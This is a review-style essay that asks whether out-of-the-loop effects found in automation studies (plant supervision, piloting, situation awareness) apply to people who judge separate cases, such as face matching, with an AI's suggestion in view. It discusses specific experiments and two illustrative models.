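# Whether Out-of-the-Loop Effects from Automation Research Appear in One-Shot AI-Advised Classification

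## Two kinds of experiment and the question between them

Human factors is the study of how people work with machines, and it combines psychology and engineering. One of its best-known findings is that people who oversee an automated process instead of running it by hand tend to notice its failures late and recover from them badly. The experiments behind this finding mostly used tasks that keep changing while the person watches, such as flying a simulated aircraft, running a plant or directing air traffic.

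Newer research studies people who get advice from artificial intelligence (AI). In these experiments, the participant usually sees a case, sees the AI's suggestion, decides, and moves on to an unrelated case. The older findings may not apply here, because the two kinds of experiment differ in several ways at once.

### Two sessions

The following session is a composite of the usual features of the older kind of experiment. A participant sits in front of a simulated plant, such as the system that keeps the air in a spacecraft cabin breathable. A controller holds oxygen and pressure within their limits. The participant has practised running the plant by hand but now mostly watches it, and has a second task, such as writing down readings at fixed times. Occasionally a component develops a fault, and an automated aid identifies the fault and perhaps repairs it. The aid is right every time for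 most of an hour, then stops working. The gauges drift, and the participant has to notice, work out what state the plant is in, and bring it back by hand while it continues to drift. The experimenter records how long this takes and how far the plant strays from its limits.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports experiments in this tradition. One experiment compared manual control of a process with three automated aids that took over different amounts of the work. People with an aid did better at both the main task and the secondary task that went with it.

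The newer kind of session lasts about ten minutes. For example, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025), in *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, recruited 320 people in five European countries through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Each person looked at 30 pairs of photographs, one pair at a time, and answered "no", "probably not", "probably yes" or "yes" when asked whether both showed the same person. After each answer, the person saw a face-matching system's suggestion and the similarity score it was based on, and could then change the answer. A control group could also change its answers but saw no suggestions.

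The researchers set the system's accuracy themselves. They started from two existing face-recognition models whose joint accuracy was above 95%. For a chosen share of the pairs, they replaced the similarity score *s* with 1 − *s*, which turns a right suggestion into a wrong one, to produce systems that were right 95%, 50% or 5% of the time. They also built a normal set and a hard set of pairs, using an earlier group's confidence ratings for each pair. Twenty people worked under each combination of system and set. The table gives the average share of correct answers before and after people saw the suggestion.

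| Machine | Normal pairs, before → after | Hard pairs, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.57 → 0.57 |
| Right 95% of the time | 0.71 → 0.80 | 0.58 → 0.65 |
| Right 50% of the time | 0.69 → 0.66 | 0.55 → 0.56 |
| Right 5% of the time | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.54 → 0.38 |

Good advice helped on both normal and hard pairs. Bad advice did little harm on normal pairs, where people mostly stuck to their first answer. But on hard pairs, the machine that was nearly always wrong lowered people's accuracy by 16 percentage points, more than twice the gain from the machine that was nearly always right.

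Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues also measured how far people moved towards the machine. They placed the answers on a scale from −2 (no) to 2 (yes), placed the machine's score on the same scale, and wherever person and machine stood at least one point apart they calculated

influence = (final answer − first answer) / (machine's suggestion − first answer).

A value of 1 means the person fully adopted the machine's answer, and 0 means they did not change their own. Where the person and the machine already agreed, any change of answer counted as negative influence. On hard pairs, the average was 0.21 for the 5% machine and 0.13 for the 95% machine. On normal pairs, both averages were close to zero. In an exit survey, people who had worked on the hard pairs rated the machines about equally useful regardless of accuracy, so it seems they could not tell good advice from bad.

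With twenty people in a group and standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.3, a drop of 0.03 means little, and the fall on hard pairs is the result worth keeping. In each set, 24 of the 30 pairs showed the same person twice, so anybody who answered yes to everything would have scored 0.80, which no group beat. The condition is useful for measuring what wrong advice can do, but less useful for predicting what it does at work, because nobody would put into service a machine that is wrong nineteen times out of twenty.

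The study's design is typical, though. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tested whether people follow AI advice when it is right and set it aside when it is wrong. In 20 of the 22, people answered before seeing the advice, and 20 used novices. Most of the tasks were classifications with a fixed right answer. Raees and Papangelis also found that researchers tend to measure reliance in one-off interactions and have seldom studied how it changes as a person keeps working with a system. They included only peer-reviewed studies with objective measures of reliance, so their counts cover only part of the research on AI advice, but that part is the relevant one for a comparison with automation experiments, which also measure performance.

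We call this arrangement one-shot AI-advised classification. A person judges a self-contained case once, with an AI's suggestion visible, and then moves to an unrelated case. "One-shot" means that the person does not return to a case after moving on, though they may revise their answer on seeing the suggestion, as in the face-matching study.

### The vocabulary of automation research

The plant operator's job is supervisory control, which means overseeing a continuous automated process and stepping in when needed. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who did much of the early work on supervisory control, distinguished it from teleoperation in which a person directly controls a remote machine. *Humanwashing* (2026), a paper on the language of humans "in the loop", returns to this distinction and adds another, between a control loop that connects the person's actions to the machine and an information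 loop that keeps the person aware of what is going on. Engineers can automate either loop without the other, and *Humanwashing* interprets the classic research on people "out of the loop" as mainly about information.

This complicates the comparison. Face-matching participants never leave the control loop, because they give every final answer themselves. Much of the dispute is about whether they can still drop out of the information loop when both photographs are in plain view.

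The information loop supplies situation awareness. The standard definition comes from Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer, who published it in 1988 and repeated it in a talk to aviation specialists (Endsley, in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*). It has three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. An operator at the first level sees that the oxygen reading has fallen, at the second understands that a valve has stuck, and at the third expects cabin oxygen to fall below its limit within a few minutes. Each level builds on the one before it, so an operator who has missed the reading is unlikely to forecast correctly.

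The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who have been supervising automation become less able to notice its failure and take over. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) explained that people may lose the skill of doing the task by hand and may also lose situation awareness. They attributed the loss of awareness to lapses of vigilance and complacency, a shift from active to passive processing of information, and a change in the feedback that reaches the operator. In their experiment, an expert system, a program that reasons from stored expert knowledge, took over a navigation task and then failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure.

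The 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, shows the problem outside the laboratory. The crew flew by programming the flight management system, which Endsley classes as supervisory control. They wanted to go to a navigation point called Rozo and entered the letter R, its identifier on their map. In the system's database, R meant Romeo, a point near Bogotá, and the aircraft banked left, away from Cali. Nothing had broken, and the system was following the route the crew had entered. The crew took more than a minute to notice that they were off course. They then spent several minutes trying to work out what had happened, while the aircraft kept descending towards terrain they seem not to have known was close.

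How much a person stands to lose in this way should depend on how much the machine does. The usual scheme divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. In a hospital, a monitor that flags abnormal symptoms helps with gathering. A program that combines the symptoms into a diagnosis covers analysis, one that recommends a treatment covers deciding, and an automatic infusion pump that gives the drug covers acting. At each stage the machine can have more or less authority. It may list options, go ahead unless somebody objects, or simply go ahead.

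A system's degree of automation depends on which stages it handles and how much authority it has at each. One system has a higher degree than another if it has at least as much authority at every stage and more at one or more of them. This ranks systems without measuring how far apart they are, and some pairs can't be ranked. For example, a system that makes a diagnosis entirely by itself and stops there is neither above nor below one that offers a tentative diagnosis and then a tentative treatment. Accuracy is separate from degree of automation, and Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues changed how often their machine was right without changing its degree of automation.

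Experimenters then have to say when they measure performance. Routine performance is how well the person and machine do together while the automation works correctly. Performance during failure has two different measures, which need to be kept separate. Return-to-manual performance is how well people do when the automation stops and they have to do its task unaided, as in the last minutes of the plant session. Wrong-advice performance is how well they do on cases where the machine is still working but its suggestion is incorrect. The face-matching study has many wrong-advice cases but no return to manual work, because its machine never stops making suggestions.

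A decision aid can fail by giving wrong advice or by giving none. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015), Wickens, Clegg and colleagues examined both kinds of failure when an aid failed for the first time after working correctly many times. They linked incorrect advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments on both phenomena, uses "automation bias" more broadly, to include both errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect automated advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the automation did not flag it.

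*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. The lumberjack effect is the claim that as the degree of automation rises, routine performance improves and performance in failure gets worse. Testing it requires measuring both kinds of performance at two or more degrees of automation. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, mostly on tasks that involve supervising a continuing process, found broad support for the effect.

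Something like the lumberjack pattern also seems to appear in the face-matching results. On hard pairs, people without a machine scored 0.57. They finished at 0.65 with the good machine and 0.38 with the bad one. The aid raised performance when it was right and lowered it when it was wrong. But the degree of automation changes only from no advice to advice, and the failure is a wrong suggestion, which is not what the plant operator had to cope with. These scores cannot show whether this is the same effect on a smaller scale or a different effect that happens to produce similar scores.

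### Where the settings differ

Engineers distinguished these two kinds of problem long before AI advice became a research topic. Bonissone (2013), in *Now that I Have a Good Theory of Uncertainty*, which dates from about 1989 but was posted later, describes the general problem of classification as recognising a situation from a collection of data and selecting the best action. The problem is static if the data stay the same while someone solves it, and dynamic if the environment changes in about the time a refined solution takes. His examples of dynamic problems include air traffic control, diagnosing an aircraft engine in flight, and choosing investments while the market moves.

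On this definition, whether a problem is static or dynamic depends on how quickly the data change relative to the time someone needs to reach an answer, not on the subject matter. A chest X-ray is static for a radiologist who needs five minutes, even though the patient's lungs will look different in a month. Blood pressure during an operation is dynamic for the anaesthetist. Bonissone also divides the assessment of a dynamic situation into a part that looks back over events and a part that projects them forward. The forward part corresponds closely to Endsley's third level of situation awareness. In a static problem such as the one with the two photographs, there is little to project, because the photographs will not change.

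The plant and photograph experiments differ on at least six features, and the distinction, though useful, covers only some of them.

1. Whether the state persists between decisions. A valve that the operator closes at minute 20 is still closed at minute 40. An answer about one pair of faces changes nothing about the next pair.

2. Whether time runs on without the person. The plant keeps drifting while the operator thinks. The photographs stay as they are.

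3. Whether all the evidence is visible at the moment of judgment. Gauges show current values, and an operator who has not followed them must reconstruct how they got there. The face-matching participant has both photographs on the screen. They may be poor evidence, but no earlier part of the story is missing.

4. Whether the person may have to take over. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) treats this as a reason to pay special attention to situation awareness and to keeping up skills, since both become much more critical when an error calls for a timely human takeover. That is a recommendation to designers and not an experimental result, but it shows why the feature deserves a place of its own. In face matching the decision was in the person's hands from the start.

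5. Whether other tasks compete for attention. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work draws their attention away from the automated task. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it. The face-matching participants had one task.

6. How rare failures are. The plant's aid fails once, after a long run of correct operation, and this is also the moment that Wickens and colleagues chose to study. Even the best face-matching machine was wrong about once in every twenty pairs, and the worst was wrong on nearly all of them. Repeated exposure to advice may matter in face matching as well, since people who started with an accurate machine and were not told that it had changed went on relying on it.

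Experimenters can vary these features separately, and ordinary work already mixes them. In a turn-based strategy game played with a program's advice, each move changes the position for the next, but the player can take as long as needed. An airport screener judges unrelated bags, but the belt keeps moving and real threats are very rare. A doctor can read unrelated scans, each with an AI's suggestion beside it, while phone calls interrupt all morning. If each feature is either present or absent, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and the two sessions described above differ on nearly all six features.

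These differences make it hard to compare the two bodies of research directly. If a failure badly affects plant operators but not face-matching participants, any of the six features could be responsible, alone or in combination, and a comparison that changes all of them at once cannot show which. Even if a failure affects both groups, people may do badly on an unfamiliar plant for different reasons than on a doubtful photograph. Anyone arguing for or against carrying the findings over therefore has to specify which features the argument depends on.

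Supervising an automated process can leave people less able to cope when the automation fails. The question is whether the same happens to people who judge separate cases with an AI's suggestion in front of them, and if so, which features of the task cause it. One answer is that the effect requires a situation that changes over time, because otherwise a person has nothing to lose track of. Another is that passive processing is enough, so anyone who accepts a machine's conclusion without working it out is exposed to the same loss, whether or not the evidence changes. A more sceptical answer is that the trade-off found in laboratories may not hold even in complex supervisory work, in which case there may be much less to carry over to separate cases than the comparison implies.

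## The case that the effects need a situation that changes over time

An operator who has followed a plant for the last ten minutes knows more than the gauges show. They know that the oxygen fell slowly at first, that opening one valve made no difference, and that the spare tank is nearly empty. On the view that the effects need a situation that changes over time, being out of the loop means losing this up-to-date picture of the process.

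Somebody comparing two photographs doesn't have to keep track of a changing situation, so ignoring the last twenty pairs doesn't make the next one harder. A wrong suggestion can still mislead them, but if the suggestions stopped, they should judge the next pair about as well as if they had never had any.

No researcher cited here defends this position in full, so the argument is reconstructed from work on dynamic tasks. It covers only the loss of situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris also attributed the effects to the loss of manual skill, but people can presumably lose a skill whether or not the situation changes over time.

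### How quickly a picture goes out of date

A small model makes the argument more exact. It is an illustration, and its numbers come from no experiment. Let x be the distance of some plant reading from its target, and suppose that it changes from one time step to the next according to

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + noise, where the noise has variance 1.

The controller removes a tenth of any deviation at each step, and random disturbances keep adding new ones. An operator who last read the gauge k steps ago can do no better than guess 0.9^k times that reading. Every disturbance since then adds to the error, though older ones have partly faded. The variance of the error is therefore

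1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … + 0.81^(k−1) = (1 − 0.9^(2k)) / (1 − 0.81).

The error variance is 1.00 at k = 1, 3.43 at k = 5 and 4.62 at k = 10. Its limit is 5.26, the value for someone who has never looked and knows only how the plant usually behaves. After ten steps, the old reading removes only about 12% of that uncertainty.

A hidden fault makes the operator's guesses less accurate. Suppose a leak starts just after the operator's last look and lowers x by 0.5 at every step. The operator still assumes the plant is working normally, so the guesses are too high on average as well as uncertain. The table gives the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the average error.

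| Steps since the last look | Plant working normally | Unnoticed leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 3.43 | 7.62 |
| 10 | 4.62 | 15.23 |
| Limit | 5.26 | 30.26 |

When the whole case is on the screen, the error depends on how clear the photographs are and how well the person compares them. It does not depend on k, so it is the same whether the person last concentrated one pair ago or fifty.

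The model leaves out the possibility that people ignore evidence they can see. In the model, looking at the gauge reduces the error to zero, but a person may look without taking in the reading, or may accept a suggestion without looking at all. The model describes one way of losing awareness of a situation, and it cannot rule out others that could occur just as easily with a still photograph.

It also makes catching up too easy. Here the operator learns everything about x from a single new reading, but could not detect a leak that way. With a leak of 0.5 per step and noise with a standard deviation of 1, an operator needs about 16 successive changes before the average shortfall is two standard errors from zero. If the plant was on target when the leak began, it will by then be about four units low. A graph of past readings would supply the missing history at once. So part of the apparent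 effect of a changing process may come from a display that shows only the present.

### What a takeover involves

*Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on how people detect failures, cites earlier work that divides the response to a failure into detecting, identifying and correcting it. A slightly finer division helps when comparing this work with separate judgments. The operator has to notice that something is wrong, rebuild a picture of the situation, decide what to do, and act within the time the process allows.

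How quickly people notice a failure depends on what form it takes. In a 1968 simulator study that Gawron describes, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot went dead, but only 5 of 216 in which it drifted slowly off course. Without a warning light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to detect the dead autopilot and 7.2 seconds to detect the drifting one. In a later study, 24 pilots first responded to a runaway roll within five seconds, but took from 13 seconds to more than four minutes to respond to a slow drift in the attitude indicator.

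Automation can also hide the early signs of a problem. Kaber and Endsley's *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* describes a Boeing 747 over the Pacific that gradually lost power in one engine. The autopilot compensated, so the pilot did not notice. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

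Regaining situation awareness means finding out what state the process is in and what is causing it. Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, cite a study of unexpected takeovers in automated cars, in which drivers who took control in time had higher situation awareness than those who did not. This is a correlation, and alert drivers may simply be better at both staying aware and taking control. Avetisyan and colleagues also distinguish drivers who are "on the loop", meaning they are still monitoring the road, from those who are out of it. Even a driver on the loop may see a pedestrian without working out what the pedestrian means for the car.

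The time an operator spends noticing a problem and rebuilding an understanding of the situation leaves less time to decide and act. Meanwhile, the plant moves further from its target, so even a correct decision can come too late to help.

Someone who gets a wrong suggestion about two faces also has to notice a problem and decide what to do, but doesn't first have to rebuild an understanding of a changing situation. If the experimenter sets a time limit, it restarts with each pair, so inattention to one pair doesn't leave less time for the next. If this account is right, performance should suffer much more when people take over from failed automation than when they lose advice on separate cases.

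### Watching and controlling

The oldest relevant experiments compare people who control a moving system with people who only watch it. In these experiments, as in nearly all the evidence in this section, the process changes over time for everyone, and the experimenters vary how much of the work the person does. The results can show what people lose when they hand over a changing process, but not that they would lose nothing if the process stayed the same.

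Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, began from two conflicting results. Young had people detect sudden changes in how a system responded to its controls, and those who watched took two to five times as long as those who were steering. Ephrath then tested people in a simulated landing, where the failures were deviations in the flight path. They missed fewer failures, and detected them sooner, in the part of the flight that the autopilot was handling. Ephrath attributed this to the extra work of flying by hand. Ephrath and Young (1981), in *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures*, later covered both sets of results in one chapter.

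To find out whether workload explained the conflict, Wickens and Kessel had five people follow a moving target on a screen, either with a control stick or by watching an autopilot do it. At some point the relation between the controls and the movement changed, and the person had to report it. In some runs, they also did an easier or harder version of a second tracking task at the same time. People who were steering detected the changes faster and were only slightly less accurate. The second task made detection worse in both conditions, but the harder version made it no worse than the easier one did. Workload therefore affects detection, but these results do not show that it could give watchers the advantage over controllers.

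Their explanation of why steering should help is more useful here than the result from five people. To detect a failure, a person needs to know roughly how the system normally behaves and how it is behaving now. A person who is steering has better access to both, because they know how they just moved the stick and can compare the system's response with what they expected. They can also feel their own hand movements start to change as they adapt to the fault. A person who is only watching sees the system move but can't easily tell the autopilot's corrections from outside disturbances.

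If the people steering adapt well to a change, the error on the screen may return to normal, leaving their hand movements as the best remaining sign of the change. This may partly explain the large difference in Young's experiment, where the watchers saw a display that another person was steering and adapting to. Wickens and Kessel also expected detection to become less likely after a long delay, because people gradually accept the faulty behaviour as normal.

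All of this fits the view that the effects need a changing situation. The person in control learns about the system by acting on it and seeing what happens. Two photographs do not respond to anything the participant does, so a participant who lets a machine compare them does not lose this kind of information.

Later work gave this explanation mixed support. Gawron reports that Kessel and Wickens tested the role of the hand by giving people a stick that either resisted movement or moved freely. They expected detection to be worse with the free-moving stick, but it was not. A further experiment fit the explanation better. Mental arithmetic interfered with detection by watchers, while a second tracking task interfered with detection by people at the controls. This would be expected if watchers rely mainly on seeing and thinking, and controllers rely partly on their own movements.

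Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, tested 18 people and found that those controlling the system detected failures faster and more accurately than those watching it. People who had first learned to control the system were also better at watching it afterwards, whereas practice at watching did not help people who then took control. So two people who are both only watching when a failure occurs can differ in how well they detect it, depending on whether they have controlled the system before. The decay model cannot explain this difference because it assumes that everyone knows the rule by which x changes. In practice people have to learn the rule, and they seem to learn it better by controlling the system.

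Gawron describes a 1977 experiment by Ephrath and Curry in which 15 professional pilots made simulated landings without outside visibility. They detected every fault when the affected axis was under automatic control, but missed some when they were flying it by hand. Other experiments found the opposite. In one, people tracked a target and managed fuel while an engine display sometimes showed a malfunction. They detected 70% of the malfunctions when they did the engine task themselves and fewer than 40% when automation handled it.

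Gawron calls the comparisons sparse and contradictory, and relays a plausible suggestion from the engineer William Rouse that controlling a system helps when it produces cues to the failure and leaves the person enough spare attention to use them. Otherwise, he suggests, it only adds work. This is compatible with the case for a changing situation, which requires only that change be necessary for the loss, not sufficient. But it means that we can't predict trouble just from a changing process and a person with nothing to do.

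### When automation improved situation awareness

The more serious objection comes from *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), an experiment on which parts of a job people can safely hand over. Endsley and Kaber divided a dynamic task into monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. They assigned these parts to the person, the computer or both in ten ways, from manual control to full automation.

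Thirty university students watched coloured boxes of different sizes move towards the centre of a screen at different speeds, and had to eliminate them before they arrived. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and penalties for letting them through. They needed a strategy because there were too many boxes to eliminate them all and a partly completed elimination earned nothing. According to Kaber and Endsley (1997), each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times, at unpredictable moments, and the student had to work by hand for one minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the simulation three times and asked what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next.

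Automating the implementing stage gave the greatest benefit while the automation worked, but students removed from that stage recovered less well when it failed. Kaber and Endsley found the slowest recovery at two levels of automation. In "batch processing", the student chose a series of targets and the computer eliminated them in order. In "automated decision making", the student and the computer both proposed strategies, and the computer chose one and carried it out.

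Situation awareness followed a different pattern. The level of automation affected how well students understood which tasks had priority and which they had completed, but had no reliable effect on how well they perceived the boxes or predicted their movement. Their understanding of the tasks was better at the four levels, including full automation, where they did not have to make the selection alone. Kaber and Endsley attributed this to the workload of monitoring, planning and selecting, which left students less time to take in the targets. The journal article likewise reports lower workload and higher situation awareness when the computer handled selection, though performance improved only slightly.

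So the loss varies even where the situation keeps changing. In the decay model, it depends on how long ago people last took in the state of the process. Handing a job to automation usually lengthens that interval because people stop looking, but it can also shorten it because they have more time to look. Defenders of the dynamic view can accept this fairly easily, since their claim is about losing track of a changing process, not about automation as such.

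The results under automated decision making are harder to explain. Students at that level understood the situation better than students at most other levels, but they recovered worse. If recovery depended mainly on understanding the situation, they should have recovered better. The design may partly explain this result, because the experimenters measured understanding in trials without failures. A student could have understood the situation well in those trials and poorly at the moment the automation stopped. Kaber and Endsley suggest that queuing targets in advance drew people's attention to future tasks and away from the present, including the computer's failure.

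That explanation still depends on a situation that changes over time. People can plan several moves ahead only if more moves are coming, and a person comparing one pair of faces has no later moves to plan. But the explanation also changes what the view claims, because these students lacked attention to what was happening at the time, and nothing in the results suggests that they had forgotten earlier events. Thirty people is a small sample for comparing ten levels, so the order of individual levels deserves less weight than the general separation between understanding and recovery.

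### A plant with three kinds of aid

Manzey and colleagues studied a task with much more to learn, in which engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. In the first experiment, 56 students spent a four-and-a-half-hour session learning the system before a second session of the same length. One group then worked by hand, and three groups had an aid that diagnosed faults. The simplest aid gave only the diagnosis. The intermediate aid also listed actions for the student to carry out, and the most automated aid carried them out itself once the student confirmed.

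The session had five 40-minute blocks, with six ordinary faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the aids were available in the middle three. Students with an aid correctly identified close to 100% of the faults, compared with 91% for the manual group. Oxygen was outside its target range for an average of 103 seconds with the most automated aid, 138 with the intermediate one and 143 with the simplest.

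Students with the most automated aid also identified faults faster, in about 21 seconds instead of 28. All three aids supplied the same diagnosis at the same time, so better information cannot explain the difference. These students seem to have accepted the diagnosis sooner. They checked it as fully as the others when that meant opening a few readings, but were more likely to stop early when they had to intervene in the plant and see how it responded.

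When the students lost the aids in the last block, they were not significantly worse at diagnosing faults, whichever aid they had used. Those who had used either of the two simpler aids kept the plant more stable than they had in the first block, while those who had used the most automated aid kept it slightly less stable. Manzey and colleagues describe the evidence for this difference as weak. It reached significance when they combined the two simpler aids and compared them with the third.

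This supports the dynamic view in one respect. Students could still diagnose a fault from a set of readings after the aid was withdrawn, and that is the part of the job most like judging a separate case. Their ability to hold a drifting plant steady did not last as well. But this was probably because those with the most automated aid had spent two hours with less practice at manual control, not because their picture of the plant was out of date. The students had a short break before the last block and started it by hand, so they did not have to take over in the middle of a developing fault. The experiment is therefore better evidence about skill than about losing track of a situation.

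Wrong advice produced a much larger effect. Near the end of the fourth block, the aid gave an incorrect diagnosis for the first time. Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid followed it, while 13 of the 14 in the manual group diagnosed the same fault correctly. The number of students who followed the incorrect diagnosis did not differ significantly among the three aids. Every student could click to open the readings needed to reject the diagnosis, and each reading stayed visible for ten seconds. Eleven of the 18 who followed the diagnosis had opened all of those readings.

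Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out why. Another 88 students used the most automated aid, which gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. The simulation stopped as soon as they accepted or rejected it, and the researchers asked what they had checked and what the readings had shown. For half the students, the aid had already made one mistake at the start of the session. Only 2 of those 44 followed the later wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. The length of the preceding run of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. After five correct diagnoses, 6 of 44 students followed the wrong one, compared with 5 of 44 after twenty. If people drifted further out of the loop the longer the automation worked, one might expect more errors after twenty. But the numbers are small, and even the longer session lasted only two hours.

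Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 6 had not opened all the necessary readings. The other 5 had, but 4 of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when the flow had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. By contrast, 73 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis could recall everything they had checked.

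Four people are too few to say how common this is, although Manzey and colleagues found a similar pattern in the first experiment. Students who detected the error spent longer on readings that conflicted with the diagnosis, while those who missed it moved on at their usual pace. The plant's state was changing in both experiments, but an out-of-date picture does not explain these errors, because the students had the current readings in front of them. In the decay model, that would have reduced their error to zero.

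## The case that passive processing is enough

The students who opened the right readings but could not report them correctly seem to have looked at the evidence without working out what it meant. On the view that passive processing is enough, this alone can produce the out-of-the-loop problem. People understand a case less well when they receive a decision about it than when they make the decision themselves, and they can receive a decision about two photographs as easily as one about an industrial plant whose state is drifting.

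A person who decides a case without help has to pick out the relevant evidence, compare it, and settle any conflicts, and in doing so learns what the decision depends on. Someone who accepts a machine's suggestion skips this work. Their decision may well be right, but they know less about the case, so they are less likely to notice when the suggestion conflicts with the evidence, even if the situation isn't changing.

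This argument, too, is partly a reconstruction. Its central idea comes from Endsley and Kiris's 1995 experiment, which they used to explain what happens when automation fails, not how people use AI advice. Kaber and Endsley came closer to the general claim when they counted passive processing of information as its own form of out-of-the-loop performance, alongside supervisory control and monitoring. By that definition, anyone who accepts a suggestion about two faces without comparing them is out of the loop, but it doesn't follow that their performance suffers.

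### The navigation experiment

In Endsley and Kiris's 1995 experiment, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the expert system failed. Endsley and Kiris also varied how much control people had while the system worked, and this strongly affected how much awareness people lost. The researchers concluded that the most likely reason for the loss was a shift from active to passive processing.

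To measure how regular the pattern was, the 2014 meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and calculated Kendall's τ, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1. For the 1995 experiment, τ was −0.84 between degree of automation and both performance after the failure and situation awareness. For workload it was 0, so the people who lost awareness had not found the work any lighter. Kendall's τ measures how consistent the order was, not how large the differences were, so a delay of half a second could produce the same τ as a delay of half a minute.

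The explanation is less certain than the pattern because, when a machine takes over more of a task, people may think less actively, but they may also look at different things and get less practice at deciding. The result can support little more than the claim that less active thinking is the most likely cause.

The comparison with AI advice depends a good deal on whether the navigation problems came one at a time. Two years earlier, the same researchers had used a task that presented cases one at a time. Endsley and Kiris (1993), in *Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft*, tested 45 Air Force pilots and 45 students to find out how an expert system should display its confidence in its recommendations. Each person saw ten still pictures of a cockpit display, then six written problems about driving. Each case had three options, and the person had to choose one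 as quickly as possible before the next case appeared. Depending on the group, the system showed its confidence in each option as a percentage, a label (high, medium or low), a bar or a rank, or did not show it. People decided fastest with the labels.

In one of the driving problems, the driver is running late and can afford only four gallons of fuel. The screen showed these options:

| Route | Fuel | Time | Expert system's probability |
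|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 4.2 gallons | 2 h 10 min | 25% |
| Two-lane highway | 3.2 gallons | 2 h 30 min | 63% |
| One-lane main road | 3.0 gallons | 3 h 5 min | 12% |

This is very close to one-shot AI-advised classification. All the evidence is on the screen and does not change, and a choice about one journey has no effect on the next. The main difference from the face-matching study is the instruction to be quick.

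The 1995 task probably had the same form, since it also involved navigation with advice from an expert system. If so, a standard source on the out-of-the-loop problem is based on a task closer to taking advice than to flying an aircraft. But the task may instead have been one long journey, in which each turn determined the next choice.

People slowed down after the expert system had failed. If the problems were separate and each arrived with all its evidence, a poor understanding of the last one could not have caused the delay, so the result would support the passive view less than it seems to. Something else would have had to carry over, perhaps a lack of practice at weighing time against fuel, a habit of waiting for the suggestion, or surprise that it was missing. Passivity could cause all of these, but none is a failure to understand the case at hand. If the problems were connected, the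 result fits the view that people lose track of a changing situation. Either way, the experiment doesn't directly show that accepting advice about a case makes people worse at judging that same case.

Also, the impairment that Endsley and Kiris found was a delay. A delay that would be dangerous in an aircraft might not matter to someone comparing photographs without a time limit, who could take twice as long and still be just as accurate.

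### How producing an answer might help

Part of the proposed mechanism is what psychologists call the generation effect, which is that people remember what they produce themselves better than what they are given. In a typical demonstration, some people read the word pair "hot – cold", while others see "hot – c___" and fill in the missing word. Those who filled in the word are more likely to remember it later. A common explanation is that producing the word makes people think about its meaning and how it relates to the other word.

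The driving problem shows how this could work within one case. A driver who compares the figures finds that the freeway needs 0.2 gallons more fuel than is available, and that the highway is 35 minutes faster than the main road. That driver knows why the highway is best, and that the freeway would have been the best choice with slightly more fuel. A driver who picks the option marked 63% may know only that the answer is the highway. If the expert system had mistakenly put 63% beside the main road, the driver who compared the figures would probably notice, and the other driver would probably take the slow road.

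The example combines two claims that need separate evidence. The generation effect is about what people remember afterwards, but noticing a mistaken 63% depends on what they understand while the figures are still on the screen, when they don't need to remember much. The effort that improves memory may plausibly improve judgment too, but evidence of better memory can't establish that.

A simple model shows what passive processing would do to performance on separate cases. It is an illustration, with numbers taken from no experiment. Suppose people work out a share *e* of the cases themselves and accept the suggestion on the rest. When they work a case out, they are right with probability *a*, whatever the machine suggests. Then their accuracy is

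- 1 − *e* + *ea* when the advice is right,
- *ea* when the advice is wrong,
- *a* when there is no advice and they have to work out every case.

The table gives the results for *a* = 0.7.

| Share of cases worked out | Right advice | Wrong advice | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.70 |

As people become more passive, they do better with right advice and worse with wrong advice, which resembles the lumberjack pattern. Unlike in the decay model, how long ago they last paid attention makes no difference. So some losses of this general kind can occur even when the situation doesn't change.

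But the last column stays the same. In this model, people who have accepted nearly every suggestion do as well as anyone else once the suggestions stop, because they then have to work out each case. The model would produce a loss like the one in 1995 only if passivity on earlier cases lowered *a* on later ones or made people take longer to reach it. The case for the passive view is therefore stronger for wrong advice than for a return to manual work.

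### Asking for an answer first

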